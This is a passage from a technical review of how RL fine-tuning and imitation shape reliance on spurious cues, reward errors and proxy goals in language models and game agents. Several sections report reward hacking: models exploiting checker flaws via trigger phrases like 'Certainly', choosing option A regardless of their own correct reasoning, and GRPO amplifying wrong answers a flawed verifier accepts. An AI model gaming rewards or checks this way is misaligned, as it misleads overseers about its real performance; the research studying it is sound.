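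However, a habit that doesn't affect reward may still change in frequency. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, studied RL with random rewards. A covariance estimate predicts no change in the policy's entropy, a measure of how varied its outputs are, but in their experiments the clipping rule reduced it. Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, found that whether entropy rises or falls depends on the prompts. When they gave random rewards to the language model OLMo 3 on 100 mathematics prompts, its entropy fell slightly and its accuracy on grade-school mathematics dropped from 86% to about 32%. On 10,000 mixed prompts, its entropy rose and its scores in mathematics, general knowledge and instruction following all collapsed. A neutral habit could plausibly become more or less common under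 such training.

### Errors in the reward

Real rewards contain mistakes, and the formula helps to predict which ones matter. If a checker gives the wrong verdict at random on 20% of both correct and incorrect answers, the expected difference in reward between two kinds of answer shrinks to 60% of its true size. With $\beta=0.25$, a habit that appears in 30% of answers and has a true disadvantage of 0.5 would then fall to 11% instead of 5%. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, concludes that random errors mostly slow learning, though they can also lower final accuracy under a KL penalty or a fixed training budget. In one study it cites, a model still reached 72.0% on a mathematics test when the rewards for 40% of the training questions were flipped, compared with 75.9% under correct rewards. Another model collapsed when 30% were flipped.

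Errors that a policy can learn to trigger are more dangerous. Gupta and Joshi report that in Egashira and colleagues' experiments, "Certainly" and "python" each guaranteed full reward, but accuracy ended at 64.3% with "Certainly" and 0.6% with "python", compared with 85.6% under a correct checker. Answers that opened with "Certainly" still worked through the arithmetic, whereas with "python" the model wrote code and followed it with an invented output.

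Egashira and colleagues then tried many three-word or three-token phrases as triggers. The outcome depended on how often a phrase appeared before RL and on whether answers containing it tended to be correct. Among phrases that went with wrong answers, common ones led to collapse but rare ones faded. By the formula alone, all of the phrases should have spread, since each guaranteed full reward. The rare ones probably faded because the models learned to answer correctly before sampling them often enough for RL to reinforce them.

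*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) provides a theory of such cases. The theory follows the path of training, whereas the exponential formula gives only the end point, and classifies errors by their effect on how fast the true reward rises.

| Error in the reward | Effect |
|---|---|
| A wrong reward that is below the policy's starting average | Usually harmless, because the output gains no probability, unless it was the best one |
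| A wrong reward for an output that the policy almost never produces | Harmless, because the output has little weight in the updates |
| Too low a reward for a mediocre output that is more common than the best one | Can speed up learning |
| A higher reward for a bad output than for the best one | Can teach the bad output |
| A middling reward for a bad output that is more common than the best one | Can stall learning |

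An error in the reward can sometimes help training. In a simulation, the best output received a reward of 1, a mediocre one 0.8 and all the others −1. The policy first moved nearly all its probability to the mediocre output, which was more common at the start, and stayed there for a long time. When the experimenters changed the mediocre output's reward from 0.8 to −1, which made the reward less accurate, the policy moved directly to the best output. Shang and colleagues prove that the delay can grow without limit as the best output's starting probability shrinks. Their proof covers a simple policy with a single input, exact gradients and outputs that share no features.

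They also tested the idea on a language model, Qwen3-1.7B, using prompts with two constraints each. One reward gave half a point for each constraint the response met, and the other gave a point only if the response met both. When one constraint was much easier for the model at the start, the half-point reward could lead it to learn only that one, while the all-or-nothing reward could teach it both. When the constraints were about equally easy, both rewards tended to work.

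Clay and colleagues found the opposite in an experiment on a single competition problem. A model that solved it in 3.9% of attempts reached only 10.2% under an all-or-nothing reward, but 92.2% with credit for intermediate steps. Their result may differ because the credit rose exponentially from step to step, so a partial solution earned far less than a complete one, and because each step was part of the route to the answer. The result is also consistent with Shang and colleagues' analysis, in which a mediocre output that resembles the best one need not block progress.

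Their categories still help only a little in choosing a reward model. Accuracy measures that used the categories usually predicted RL results better than ordinary accuracy did, but the correlation stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative.

### A cue that is usually right

The brake light differs from a pointless search because it is a feature of the input. Suppose the right action depends on a cause, such as a pedestrian in the road, and a cue, such as the brake light, agrees with the cause in a share $\rho$ of the training cases. The right action gets a reward of 1 and the wrong one gets 0. A policy that follows the cause gets full reward and can reach zero imitation loss. A policy that uses only the cue minimizes its imitation loss by giving probability $\rho$ to the action the cue indicates, which leaves a loss of $-\rho\log_2\rho-(1-\rho)\log_2(1-\rho)$ bits per decision.

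| Agreement $\rho$ | Reward lost by always following the cue | Lowest imitation loss using only the cue |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 bits |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.08 bits |
| 0.8 | 0.20 | 0.72 bits |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 1 bit |

When the spurious feature is perfectly correlated with the cause ($\rho=1$), neither imitation nor RL favors a policy that relies on the cause over one that relies on the spurious feature. The two policies act identically in every training case, so more training of the same kind won't help.

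*Learned Reporting Preferences in RLVR Can Conflict with the Current Request* (Chang, Zhang and Wu, 2026) gives a real example, in which a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model was trained with RL on grade-school mathematics. Every training prompt asked for the answer in a box, and the reward required a correct boxed answer, so following the requested format and always using a box earned the same reward. The model was then tested on prompts that asked for the answer after four hash signs instead. Before RL, 95.5% of its responses used the hash signs as requested. After RL, that rate was 35 to 74 percentage points lower in four of five runs and 2.5 points higher in the fifth. Most of the responses that left out the hash signs used a box. The runs differed in their random seeds, so the reward did not determine which rule the model would learn.

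When asked for a box, models that Chang and colleagues trained with the hash format still used one in at least 99.5% of responses. The reward can't explain this asymmetry either, because it favoured the requested format equally in both cases. The model's existing tendencies may have made "always use a box" the easier rule to learn.

At $\rho=0.8$, a policy that follows the cue loses a fifth of the reward and has an imitation loss of at least 0.72 bits (0.50 nats, the unit used in the cross-entropy examples at the start). Both objectives now favour the cause. But the optimal policy under a KL penalty can still rely heavily on the cue. If the imitation policy follows the cue 99% of the time in a case where the cue is wrong, the formula lowers this only to 64% with $\beta=0.25$, but almost to zero with $\beta=0.04$.

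### Why the easy feature often wins

The formula also assumes that training can set the probabilities for each input separately. Shapira and colleagues call this setting idealised, and *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) notes that PPO and GRPO in practice optimise only approximations of the objective. A neural network uses the same parameters for all inputs, so training on one input changes its behaviour on others. The formula describes the best outputs for the training inputs but does not predict what a network will do with new ones. This matters for the reliance gap because testers often measure it on edited inputs that never occur in practice.

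RL can increase reliance on the cue even when the reward is entirely correct, if the policy can detect the cue but has not learned to detect the cause. With $\rho=0.8$, ideal imitation makes such a policy follow the cue 80% of the time. Following the cue gives an average reward of 0.8 and going against it gives 0.2, so RL at $\beta=0.25$ raises the rate of following the cue to 98%. Average reward rises from 0.68 to 0.79, and the reliance gap widens from 60 points to 96.

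Which feature the network learns to detect therefore matters a great deal, and networks tend to favour ones that are easy to detect. Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (*On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, 2023) distinguish a feature's predictivity (how reliably it indicates the answer) from its availability (how easily a model can extract it). They trained classifiers on artificial data with two features, one that predicted the label 90% of the time and another that predicted it 85% of the time but had a signal 64 times as strong. Networks relied on the stronger signal much more than an optimal classifier would. This bias was greater in deeper networks, and linear models showed little of it.

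These experiments used supervised learning, and even the better feature was imperfect, so they don't show that a network would ignore a perfectly reliable cause forever. Availability may also depend on $\rho$. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) found that a shortcut became more available as its correlation with the true label increased. A higher $\rho$ would then make the cue easier to learn and also reduce the penalty for following it.

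If imitation has taught the policy to follow the cue, RL has to correct it through the cases where the cue is wrong, which can give a very weak signal. Let $p$ be the probability that the policy takes the right action in such a case. With two possible actions, the slope of the expected reward with respect to the log-odds of the right action is $p(1-p)$. When the policy imitates a correct demonstration, the corresponding slope is $1-p$. At $p=0.01$ these are 0.0099 and 0.99, so imitation pushes towards the right action a hundred times as strongly.

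Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023) prove in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models* that the expected RL gradient for an input approaches zero as the rewards of the policy's own attempts become nearly equal, even if those rewards are far below the maximum. They found many such inputs in three of the seven text-generation datasets they examined. A small amount of imitation before RL can restore the gradient. On some datasets, RL after supervised fine-tuning on only 1% of the inputs reached 96% of the reward it reached after fine-tuning on all of them.

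GRPO partly compensates by rescaling rewards within each group, but only if at least one attempt in the group succeeds. At $p=0.01$, 92% of groups of eight attempts and 53% of groups of 64 contain no success. If $\rho$ is 0.99, only one prompt in a hundred is a counterexample, so about one in 1,300 groups of eight would contain a success on a counterexample.

Clay and colleagues rewarded models only for producing an exact film quotation, and the results depended heavily on how often a model produced it before this training. Qwen3-1.7B rose from 0.48% to 10.0%, but a copy first trained by imitation to 14% reached 98.7%. Qwen2-7B rose from 3.52% to 99.9%, while a copy trained to suppress the quotation stayed at 0%. A more informative reward can help when success is rare. Credit for near matches, for example, brought Qwen3-1.7B to nearly 50%.

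Following a cue that is right 80% of the time may also hold a policy back, much as the mediocre output does in Shang and colleagues' work. Following the cue earns 0.8 on average, and at the start the policy does this far more often than it follows the cause. This is only an analogy, because their theorem concerns single outputs and not strategies across many inputs. It suggests that engineers could help by leaving out many of the cases where cue and cause agree, since at $\rho=0.5$ following the cue earns no more than guessing. Minimax-regret training has a similar aim, concentrating practice on situations where the policy falls furthest short of the best possible reward.

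## Experiments that plant a cue in language-model training

Researchers can find out which feature a model learns from a reward by adding irrelevant text to training prompts, controlling how often it accompanies the right behaviour, and testing the model on prompts where the text no longer predicts that behaviour. Most such experiments add the text during RL, so they provide more evidence about how reliance on it arises than about how RL removes that reliance.

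### Features that are easy or hard to detect

In *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features*, Cruz, Pona and colleagues (2023) started with a version of GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, that had already been fine-tuned on film reviews. They gave it the opening words of a review and trained it with PPO, rewarding a positive continuation if the prompt contained a target feature and a negative one if it didn't. A separate classifier judged whether the continuation was positive or negative.

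In one task, each prompt began with a rating out of ten. The target feature was a high rating, and the spurious feature was the word "review" after the rating. Training prompts contained both features, neither, or only the spurious one. The share with only the spurious feature, $p$, measures the evidence against relying on that feature, and the two features agree in the remaining $1-p$. Prompts with only the target feature appeared only in the tests.

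Cruz and colleagues tested two hypotheses. The extractability hypothesis is that RL makes a model rely more on features it could already detect easily. The evidence hypothesis is that the amount of evidence for or against a feature in the training data predicts whether the model will rely on it, so more counterexamples should reduce reliance on the spurious feature.

They measured extractability as a description length. A classifier learns to detect the feature, and the description length is roughly the number of bits needed to send the feature's labels to someone who already has the prompts. A label that the classifier predicts with probability 0.5 takes one bit, while one predicted with probability 0.99 takes 0.014 bits. If the classifier learns quickly, most labels take few bits, so an easily extracted feature has a short description length.

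| Target feature | Spurious feature | Bits for target | Bits for spurious feature | Share $p$ needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hyphen at the start | Even number of spaces | 159 | 897 | 0 |
| "Film" instead of "movie" | "A" at the start | 174 | 113 | 0.01 |
| High rating | The word "review" | 207 | 117 | 0.05 |
| Even number of spaces | Hyphen at the start | 907 | 171 | 0.5 |

The last column gives the share of counterexamples at which the model earned high reward on prompts with only the spurious feature. When the target was much easier to detect than the spurious feature, the model needed no counterexamples. As the target became relatively harder to detect, the required share rose from 1% to 50% of prompts.

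The figure of 0.5 is misleading, though, because at that value only a quarter of the training prompts contain the target, so a model that always writes negatively is right three-quarters of the time. It also does well on prompts with only the spurious feature, since these all call for negative text. In this task, reward on prompts with both features dropped sharply, and Cruz and colleagues suggest that the model had learned to write negatively whatever the prompt.

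Even genuine success on those prompts would not prove that the model ignores the spurious feature. The rule "write positively only if both features are present" depends on that feature and fits every training prompt at any value of $p$, but fails when the target appears alone. Counterexamples of one kind can therefore rule out the simplest shortcut without ruling out this rule. More counterexamples improved results on prompts with only the target in the rating task, but didn't reliably help in most of the other tasks.

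Cruz and colleagues took their design from a study of supervised fine-tuning by Lovering and colleagues, who had found the same two patterns. Under RL, models seemed to have more trouble with prompts that contained only the target, and the drop on prompts with both features was much larger. The comparison is loose because the supervised models classified text, while GPT-2 had to write it. Cruz and colleagues also discarded RL runs that did badly on prompts with neither feature.

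### Cues that trigger a harmless action

When GPT-2 followed the wrong feature in those tasks, it lost reward on every counterexample. The pointless searches that Yang and colleagues studied do not necessarily reduce reward.

The experiment used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a language model already trained with SFT and RL from human feedback, and gave it a web search tool and a Python interpreter. Training consisted of 30 steps of GRPO on 500 factual questions and 500 mathematics problems, with rewards only for correct final answers. In each run, every factual question carried the same cue and no mathematics problem did. The tests used mathematics problems with and without the cue, taken from DeepMath, the source of the training problems, and from GSM8K, a set of grade-school problems.

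| Cue in the factual questions | Extra searches, DeepMath | Extra searches, GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Label resembling a web-index entry | 19.9 points | 39.2 points |
| Tag reading "REFERENCE" | 7.7 points | 20.1 points |
| Instruction to put the answer in tags | 21.7 points | 9.5 points |

Before this training, none of the three cues changed the search rate by more than 0.4 points, so GRPO produced nearly all of the reliance. The habit sometimes hurt accuracy. Accuracy on GSM8K was 81.6% with the instruction about answer tags and 93.4% without it. The searches probably don't explain the whole difference, since the search rate was only 9.5%.

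Yang and colleagues also tried the reverse, adding cues that suggested Python, such as a notebook header, to the mathematics problems. These cues raised Python calls on factual questions by at most 5.2 points. A model trained without cues showed a gap of 5.3 points in one of the same tests, so differences of this size are weak evidence that the cues had an effect.

They link this asymmetry to what the model had learned. During training, its accuracy rose from about 45% to 75% on factual questions but stayed between 45% and 50% on DeepMath. The model had learned to use search effectively but made little progress with Python, and it formed a shortcut only for search.

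The Python cues might simply have been weaker, so Yang and colleagues swapped the cues between the two tasks. Python cues in the factual questions raised needless searches by at most 3.5 points, even though the model was learning to search well. Search cues in the mathematics problems did not meaningfully increase needless Python calls. A strong shortcut thus seemed to require both a tool that the model was learning to use and a cue that already suggested that tool. The second condition resembles extractability, although they did not measure description lengths.

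The evidence that the shortcut exists is stronger than the evidence that it depends on the model's competence with the tool. The experiment compares only one tool the model learned to use, search, with one it didn't, Python, and the two differ in many other ways. Each condition was also run only once. A more direct test would continue the mathematics training until Python use improved, then check whether the Python cues began to work.

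Weakening the correlation reduced the effect. For the instruction about answer tags, the gap on DeepMath depended on how many of the training questions with the cue were factual:

| Factual share of questions with the cue | Extra searches, DeepMath |
|---|---|
| 100% | 21.7 points |
| 90% | 12.1 points |
| 80% | 11.7 points |
| 70% | 0.0 points |
| 60% | 1.4 points |
| 50% | 2.1 points |

The sudden drop below 80% comes from one cue and one run at each level, so it is weak evidence for a threshold. Any threshold also differs between tasks, because one counterexample in a hundred was enough in the "film" task. The reward may explain part of the difference, since only the "film" task directly penalized the model for following the cue.

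To reduce the effect of the cues, Yang and colleagues penalized unnecessary tool calls. Another language model, GPT-5 Nano, judged from the question and each tool call whether a competent model could have answered without that tool. A correct answer added 1 to the reward, and each call judged unnecessary subtracted 0.5. With this tool-necessity reward, none of the three search cues raised the search rate by more than 0.3 points, and accuracy on the mathematics tests stayed about the same or improved. On those tests, the cues would also have no effect on a model that had stopped searching altogether, so tests on questions that do need a search are just as important.

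*Making Bias Non-Predictive* (2026) penalises the model's response to the cue itself. A correct answer earns 1, with a penalty of 0.5 for failing to resist a misleading cue and 0.3 for going against a correct one. Both approaches require designers to identify the bad behaviour or the cue in advance.

### When RL removes a sensitivity

The search cues in Yang and colleagues' experiment barely affected the models at first, so RL had little reliance to remove. A newer experiment by Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Of Chains and Gains*, includes cues that did affect the model from the start. They trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a vision-language model that takes both images and text, to rate the quality of photographs, and rewarded it for ratings close to the average human rating.

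The researchers added one of two versions of a cue to each prompt, such as a supposed preliminary rating of 4.50 or 1.50. In one GRPO run, the higher version accompanied the better images about 90% of the time. In the other, they shuffled the cues so the cues carried no information about quality. Both runs used the same images in the same order with the same settings, so this is one of the cleanest comparisons available.

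To measure reliance, Li and colleagues showed the model each test image with both versions of the cue and averaged the difference in its ratings:

| Cue | Before this training | After RL, cue shuffled | After RL, cue about 90% reliable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letter A or B | −0.013 | −0.004 | 0.108 |
| Neutral sentence, eight times or once | −0.034 | −0.009 | 0.587 |
| Source described as good or bad | 0.235 | 0.006 | 1.360 |
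| Preliminary rating of 4.50 or 1.50 | 0.820 | 0.007 | 1.372 |

RL almost eliminated the model's sensitivity to the preliminary rating when the rating was uninformative, but increased it when the rating was usually right. The algorithm, reward and starting model were the same in both cases, so the rating's correlation with quality determined whether sensitivity rose or fell. The results with letters and repeated sentences show that RL can also make a model rely on text with no apparent connection to quality.

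A change in accuracy can hide a change in how much a model relies on a cue. Li and colleagues reversed the preliminary ratings in the test, so that good images came with low ones. The original model's ratings then had a rank correlation of −0.315 with human judgements, compared with −0.011 after RL with the 90% cue. The model did better even though the cue now shifted its ratings more, presumably because it had also become better at judging the images. Part of the larger shift could come from the model spreading its ratings more widely, since the shift is measured in rating points.

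It is also debatable whether a cue that is right 90% of the time is spurious here. A person estimating quality would sensibly give weight to a reliable preliminary rating. The letter A or B provides the same kind of evidence, but only because the experimenters created the correlation.

RL can improve a model's accuracy on questions about images even when the training images are blank. *Same Reward, Different Skills* (2026) trained models with a verifiable reward on geometry problems from the Geometry3K benchmark, but replaced every training image with a plain grey canvas. When tested with real images, models with 3 billion parameters still achieved about half of the usual gain, and those with 7 billion achieved nearly four-fifths. The experiment has no planted cue, so it doesn't identify what the models learned.

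### Cues that are always right

When the cue is always correct, the outcome depends on what is easy for the model to learn. In *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*, Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026) turned grade-school problems into multiple-choice questions whose correct answer was always option A. They trained models from three families with GRPO and compared them with control models trained on the same questions with shuffled options.

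On 135 new questions with shuffled options, the control version of Qwen2.5-1.5B answered about 67% correctly and chose A on about 33%. The version trained with the cue answered about 26% correctly and chose A on 99%. Larger Qwen2.5 models mostly continued to solve the problems, but Llama 3.1-8B fell from 82% accuracy to 31%, so size alone does not explain the difference.

Some of the affected models could still do the arithmetic, so forgetting does not fully explain the collapse in accuracy. The biased Qwen2.5-1.5B wrote the correct number in its reasoning and then chose a wrong option in about 29% of its responses, compared with 0.2% for the control. In one example, a model calculated that the answer was 2, which was option D, and then selected A.

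The training schedule may have encouraged the models to always choose A. In the first of three stages, they had to answer with only a letter, without writing out a calculation, which made this shortcut much easier than solving the problem. Mishra and colleagues did not test a version without this stage.

A further experiment tested whether more RL could undo the habit. Qwen2.5-3B had reached the right number but then chosen a wrong option in 19% of responses. After 200 more GRPO steps with shuffled options, it no longer did this. For Qwen2.5-1.5B, the rate fell from 29% to 18%. In two of its three runs, it also still chose A on about 84% of questions in a small test covering biology, logic and other subjects. Recovery may be slow because a policy that almost always chooses A rarely produces the alternatives that RL could reinforce.

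The preference for option A even affected a question about careers in which one option was to earn money by killing people. The biased Qwen2.5-1.5B chose that option in 84% of samples when it was option A and never when it was option B, which shows that the model was responding to position rather than content. After the 200 corrective steps, it still chose killing in 70% of samples when it was option A. This is a single prompt, however, and most of the larger models chose killing in close to 0% of samples.

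A less visible cue can have a similar effect. In *When Confidence Rises Too Early*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) hid the answer to each mathematics problem in its question number and trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with GRPO. The trained model failed when the hint was missing or misleading. They continued training until the model's reward exceeded that of a model trained without the hint, so the result shows that RL can teach a model such a shortcut but not how often it would.

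Models don't always learn to rely on a cue, even when it perfectly predicts the task. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) describes an imitation experiment with OpenVLA, a model that controls a robot from images and written instructions. A tag identified the task in every training frame, but after 15,005 steps, removing the tag or switching it to another task changed no result by more than five points. The paper attributes this to the written instruction, which the model could already use and which fitted the data equally well. This agrees with the extractability hypothesis, since the model relied on the feature it could already use.

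### Imitation compared with preference training

Only one of the larger planted-cue studies includes imitation as a separate condition. In *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models*, Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues (2025) compared SFT with two preference-based methods, direct preference optimization (DPO) and Kahneman-Tversky optimization (KTO). They trained Llama models with 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters on two versions of each of nine data sets, one with the spurious pattern in 10% of the examples and one with it in 90%, for a total of 162 trained models.

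DPO has the same theoretical optimum as RL with a KL penalty. Rearranging the formula for the optimal policy $\pi^*$ expresses the reward through the policy itself:

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x).$$

The last term is the same for every answer to a prompt, so it cancels when two answers are compared. DPO therefore needs no separate reward. Given a preferred answer $y^+$ and a rejected answer $y^-$, it minimises

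$$-\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^+\mid x)}{\pi_0(y^+\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^-\mid x)}{\pi_0(y^-\mid x)}\right),$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. KTO uses single answers marked as desirable or undesirable instead of pairs.

Neither method in this study was on-policy RL, because all the answers came from a fixed data set. Suppose the data contain a spurious feature, such as dates that appear in correct answers but not in incorrect ones. A model might then start adding dates to wrong answers. On-policy RL with an accurate check would give those answers low reward, whereas DPO on fixed data would never train on them.

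The table shows average accuracy across the three models, first with 10% and then with 90% of the examples contaminated.

| Task and spurious pattern | SFT | DPO | KTO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, certain words in correct solutions | 55.1% → 56.7% | 77.5% → 78.1% | 80.2% → 80.7% |
| Mathematics, all answers from 1 to 5 | 53.8% → 64.3% | 78.7% → 77.9% | 80.0% → 75.1% |
| Documents, keyword in correct answers | 46.6% → 46.9% | 30.5% → 30.7% | 31.1% → 30.6% |
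| Documents, date in correct answers | 39.9% → 42.3% | 31.1% → 30.2% | 30.4% → 31.7% |
| Documents, answer late in the passage | 43.9% → 32.0% | 30.5% → 30.1% | 30.2% → 29.0% |
| Documents, correct answer always "no answer" | 46.5% → 10.8% | 30.9% → 28.4% | 30.7% → 20.0% |
| Instructions, tiny permitted vocabulary | 38.5% → 32.9% | 40.1% → 37.1% | 38.4% → 39.9% |

The preference methods were more accurate on mathematics, and SFT was more accurate on most of the document questions. Accuracy on the two remaining instruction tasks was 13.3% or less, too low to support much of a comparison. Shuieh and colleagues conclude that the best method depends on the task and the type of spurious pattern.

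These accuracy levels are weak evidence of reliance, however. SFT already led on document questions at 10% contamination, and its accuracy also fell the most as contamination rose, by 36 points in the "no answer" task. On mathematics, SFT was less accurate but did not get worse with more contamination. Planted words and dates hardly changed the accuracy of any method, and the study did not measure how often models inserted them needlessly.

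The training settings differed too. SFT went through the data three times, with a learning rate four times as high as KTO's and nearly seven times as high as DPO's. The preference-trained models may therefore have stayed closer to their starting point, which would make them look stable whatever the data contained. Scores from before this training would help show whether that happened, but the detailed results don't include them.

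Offline preference results also don't reliably predict the results of on-policy RL. In *Can Post-Training Transform LLMs into Causal Reasoners?* (2026), online RL methods raised average performance on a robustness test of causal reasoning by 40.3 points from a starting level of 50.1%. SFT raised it by 16.2 points, and offline RL methods didn't improve it.

### The missing comparison

The main planted-cue studies vary different things, so their results can't be combined into a direct comparison of imitation and RL.

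| Study | Training that contains the cue | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Cruz and colleagues | PPO | Different shares of counterexamples |
| Yang and colleagues | GRPO | GRPO without the cue, and with weaker correlations |
| Li and colleagues | GRPO | GRPO with the cue shuffled |
| Mishra and colleagues | GRPO | GRPO with shuffled options |
| Shuieh and colleagues | SFT, DPO or KTO | The other methods, and less contamination |

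None of these studies trains one copy of a model by imitation and another by on-policy RL on the same cue with matched data. None plants a cue in demonstrations and then compares RL with the same amount of further imitation. Li and colleagues come closest to showing that RL removes reliance on a cue, but the sensitivity that RL removed came from the model's earlier training, which they did not control.

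*Beyond Perception Errors* (2026) applies SFT and GRPO to the same data splits, using board games with standard and inverted rules. Training under one rule improved performance under that rule and worsened it under the opposite one. The experiment tests whether a learned rule transfers, not whether a model relies on an irrelevant cue.

In *Many Biases, One Circuit* (2026), fine-tuning on about 200 ordinary assistant examples, none with a cue, made a base model follow misleading hints in a chat format. Such hints had a larger effect on the final RL version of a model than on its DPO version in 12 of 13 paired tests. These tests don't isolate which part of the RL training caused the increase.

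*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) applies GRPO to SFT models that already produced wrong answers a flawed checker accepted. In one setting, the share of accepted answers that were wrong rose from 56.2% to 97.8%, while the share of all answers that were correct fell from 30.5% to 2.2%. Errors present after imitation can therefore become more common when RL rewards them.

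## Games: proxy goals, forgotten skills and the order of training

The language models in the planted-cue experiments had already learned a lot before RL began, so it is hard to separate the effect of RL from that of earlier training. Agents that play simple games can start RL with random weights, so if one learns the wrong goal, imitation can't be the cause.

### A coin that was always on the right

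In the platform game CoinRun, the agent starts on the left, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns 10 points for reaching a coin. In 2021, Langosco and colleagues altered the game so that the coin always lay at the right end of each level, next to a wall. They trained agents with PPO on 100,000 computer-generated levels, then tested them on levels with the coin in a random place. The agents still got past the obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

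The reward was correct throughout, but running right earned as much as going for the coin in every training level. Running right was probably easier to learn, because it doesn't require recognising a coin. The coin still influenced the agents somewhat, since they missed it less often than a policy that couldn't see it would have.

Langosco and colleagues also tested what PPO's value function had learned. They compared its predictions with and without a visible coin, using 950 images from different stages of the levels. The coin made no discernible difference, but the predictions were much higher at the end of a level. They then made the end wall permeable. The agent ran through it in all 114 episodes in which it reached the wall, even though the predicted value peaked just before the wall. Training on a single reward had apparently produced two different proxies in the same agent, moving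 right in the policy and being at the wall in the value function.

Placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the failure, and more randomisation helped further. An agent that always runs right loses at most 2% of its reward in such training, so even a small penalty can be enough to change what it learns. In a maze game, however, a little randomisation was not enough. The agent learned to go to the top right corner, where the cheese had always been. It still relied on location when the cheese could appear anywhere in a small region around the corner, and stopped only when the region was quite large. With a small region, going to the corner and searching from there presumably still earned most of the reward.

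Two other mazes from the same paper show different kinds of proxy. In one, the agent trained with a yellow diagonal line as its goal and then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It chose the gem 89% of the time, though training had not determined whether colour or shape should count.

In the other maze, the agent collected keys and earned reward only for opening chests with them. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so almost every key was useful. In test levels with twice as many keys as chests, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. Sometimes it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the keys displayed in its inventory. Collecting keys was a proxy goal that had helped the agent earn reward in training, and the agent kept pursuing it when extra keys were no longer useful.

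### Practising where the policy does worst

Counterexamples can be too rare in training for ordinary RL to correct a proxy goal. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, work out when this can happen and propose a remedy. They call a level "distinguishing" if a policy that is optimal for the proxy can fall more than $C$ short of the best true return there. Let $\alpha$ be the share of distinguishing levels in training and $\beta$ their share in deployment. On all other levels, a policy that is optimal for the proxy also achieves the best true return. Returns lie between 0 and 1.

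Ordinary RL aims to maximise average return over the training levels, but in practice it gets only within some margin $\varepsilon$ of the best average. A policy that always pursues the proxy loses at most 1 in each distinguishing level and nothing elsewhere, so its average loss is at most $\alpha$. If $\alpha\le\varepsilon$, training can end with this policy. In deployment, its average loss can exceed $\beta C$. For example, with $\alpha=0.01$, $\beta=1$ and $C=0.5$, the policy loses at most 0.01 on average in training but could lose more than 0.5 on average in deployment.

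The remedy uses regret, the difference between the best possible return in a level and the return that the policy gets. If $V(\pi;\theta)$ is the expected return of policy $\pi$ in level $\theta$, the objective is

$$\min_\pi\max_\theta G(\pi;\theta),\qquad G(\pi;\theta)=\max_{\pi'}V(\pi';\theta)-V(\pi;\theta).$$

An adversary picks the levels where regret is highest, and the policy trains on them. If the policy can observe which level it is in, some policy has zero regret everywhere. Any policy within $\varepsilon$ of that optimum has a regret of at most $\varepsilon$ in every level, so its average regret in deployment is also at most $\varepsilon$, whatever the mix of levels. At $\varepsilon=0.02$, the loss in the example falls from more than 0.5 to at most 0.02.

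This guarantee is strong partly because it relies on strong assumptions. The agent must get within 0.02 of the best return in every level, which is much harder than doing so on average. The adversary must also be able to reach the levels that distinguish the cue from the goal, and the reward must be correct in those levels. If engineers never anticipated a situation in which cue and goal separate, their simulator may be unable to produce it.

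Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested the approach in three grid mazes. In the first, the cheese was usually in a corner. In the second, it was usually on a dish. The third was a version of the keys and chests task. They varied $\alpha$ from 0.001% to 10%, with 0% and 100% for comparison. Ordinary RL with randomly drawn levels learned the proxy in the corner and keys tasks unless about 10% of levels were distinguishing. In the dish task, 1% was enough to prevent this, and in CoinRun no more than 2% had been needed, so there seems to be no general threshold.

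The regret-based methods store levels with high estimated regret and train on them repeatedly. One of them, ACCEL, also edits stored levels to make similar ones. In the corner task, all the regret-based methods learned the intended goal when 1% of the levels were distinguishing. ACCEL did so in all three tasks, even when one level in 100,000 was distinguishing, provided it was given the best possible return in each level.

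Designers usually don't know the best possible return in a level, so in practice they estimate regret as the highest return ever achieved there minus the policy's current average. With this estimate, ACCEL did worse than ordinary RL in the keys task. The policy rarely got a high return by chance in levels with few chests, so the estimated regret for those levels was too low and the adversary selected them too rarely.

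The same weakness could matter for reinforcement fine-tuning, although these agents had no imitation stage. If a cloned policy's habit makes it fail a level every time, its highest return and current average return are both low, so the estimated regret is close to zero. Similarly, GRPO gets no signal when every attempt in a group fails.

### What a second stage leaves in place

CoinRun has only one training stage. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) studied how an earlier goal affects a later one. They trained agents to find an object in a maze, then trained most of them again with a different object. Both stages used RL, so the experiment bears on imitation only by analogy.

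The goal objects came in three colours and four shapes, which makes 12 possible goals. An agent received a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and lost 0.1 for every other step. Each stage was 3 million steps of PPO in newly generated mazes. Brown and Young trained one agent on each of the 12 goals, then trained copies of each agent on each of the eight red or black goals. This gave 12 one-stage and 96 two-stage agents, a total of 108 in the main analysis.

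They tested every agent in mazes containing two objects and recorded which one it reached first, if either. The test objects included a new colour and two new shapes. Each agent played 100 episodes with each of the 276 possible pairs of the 24 objects. Training had never required a choice between objects, so the agents could have behaved erratically.

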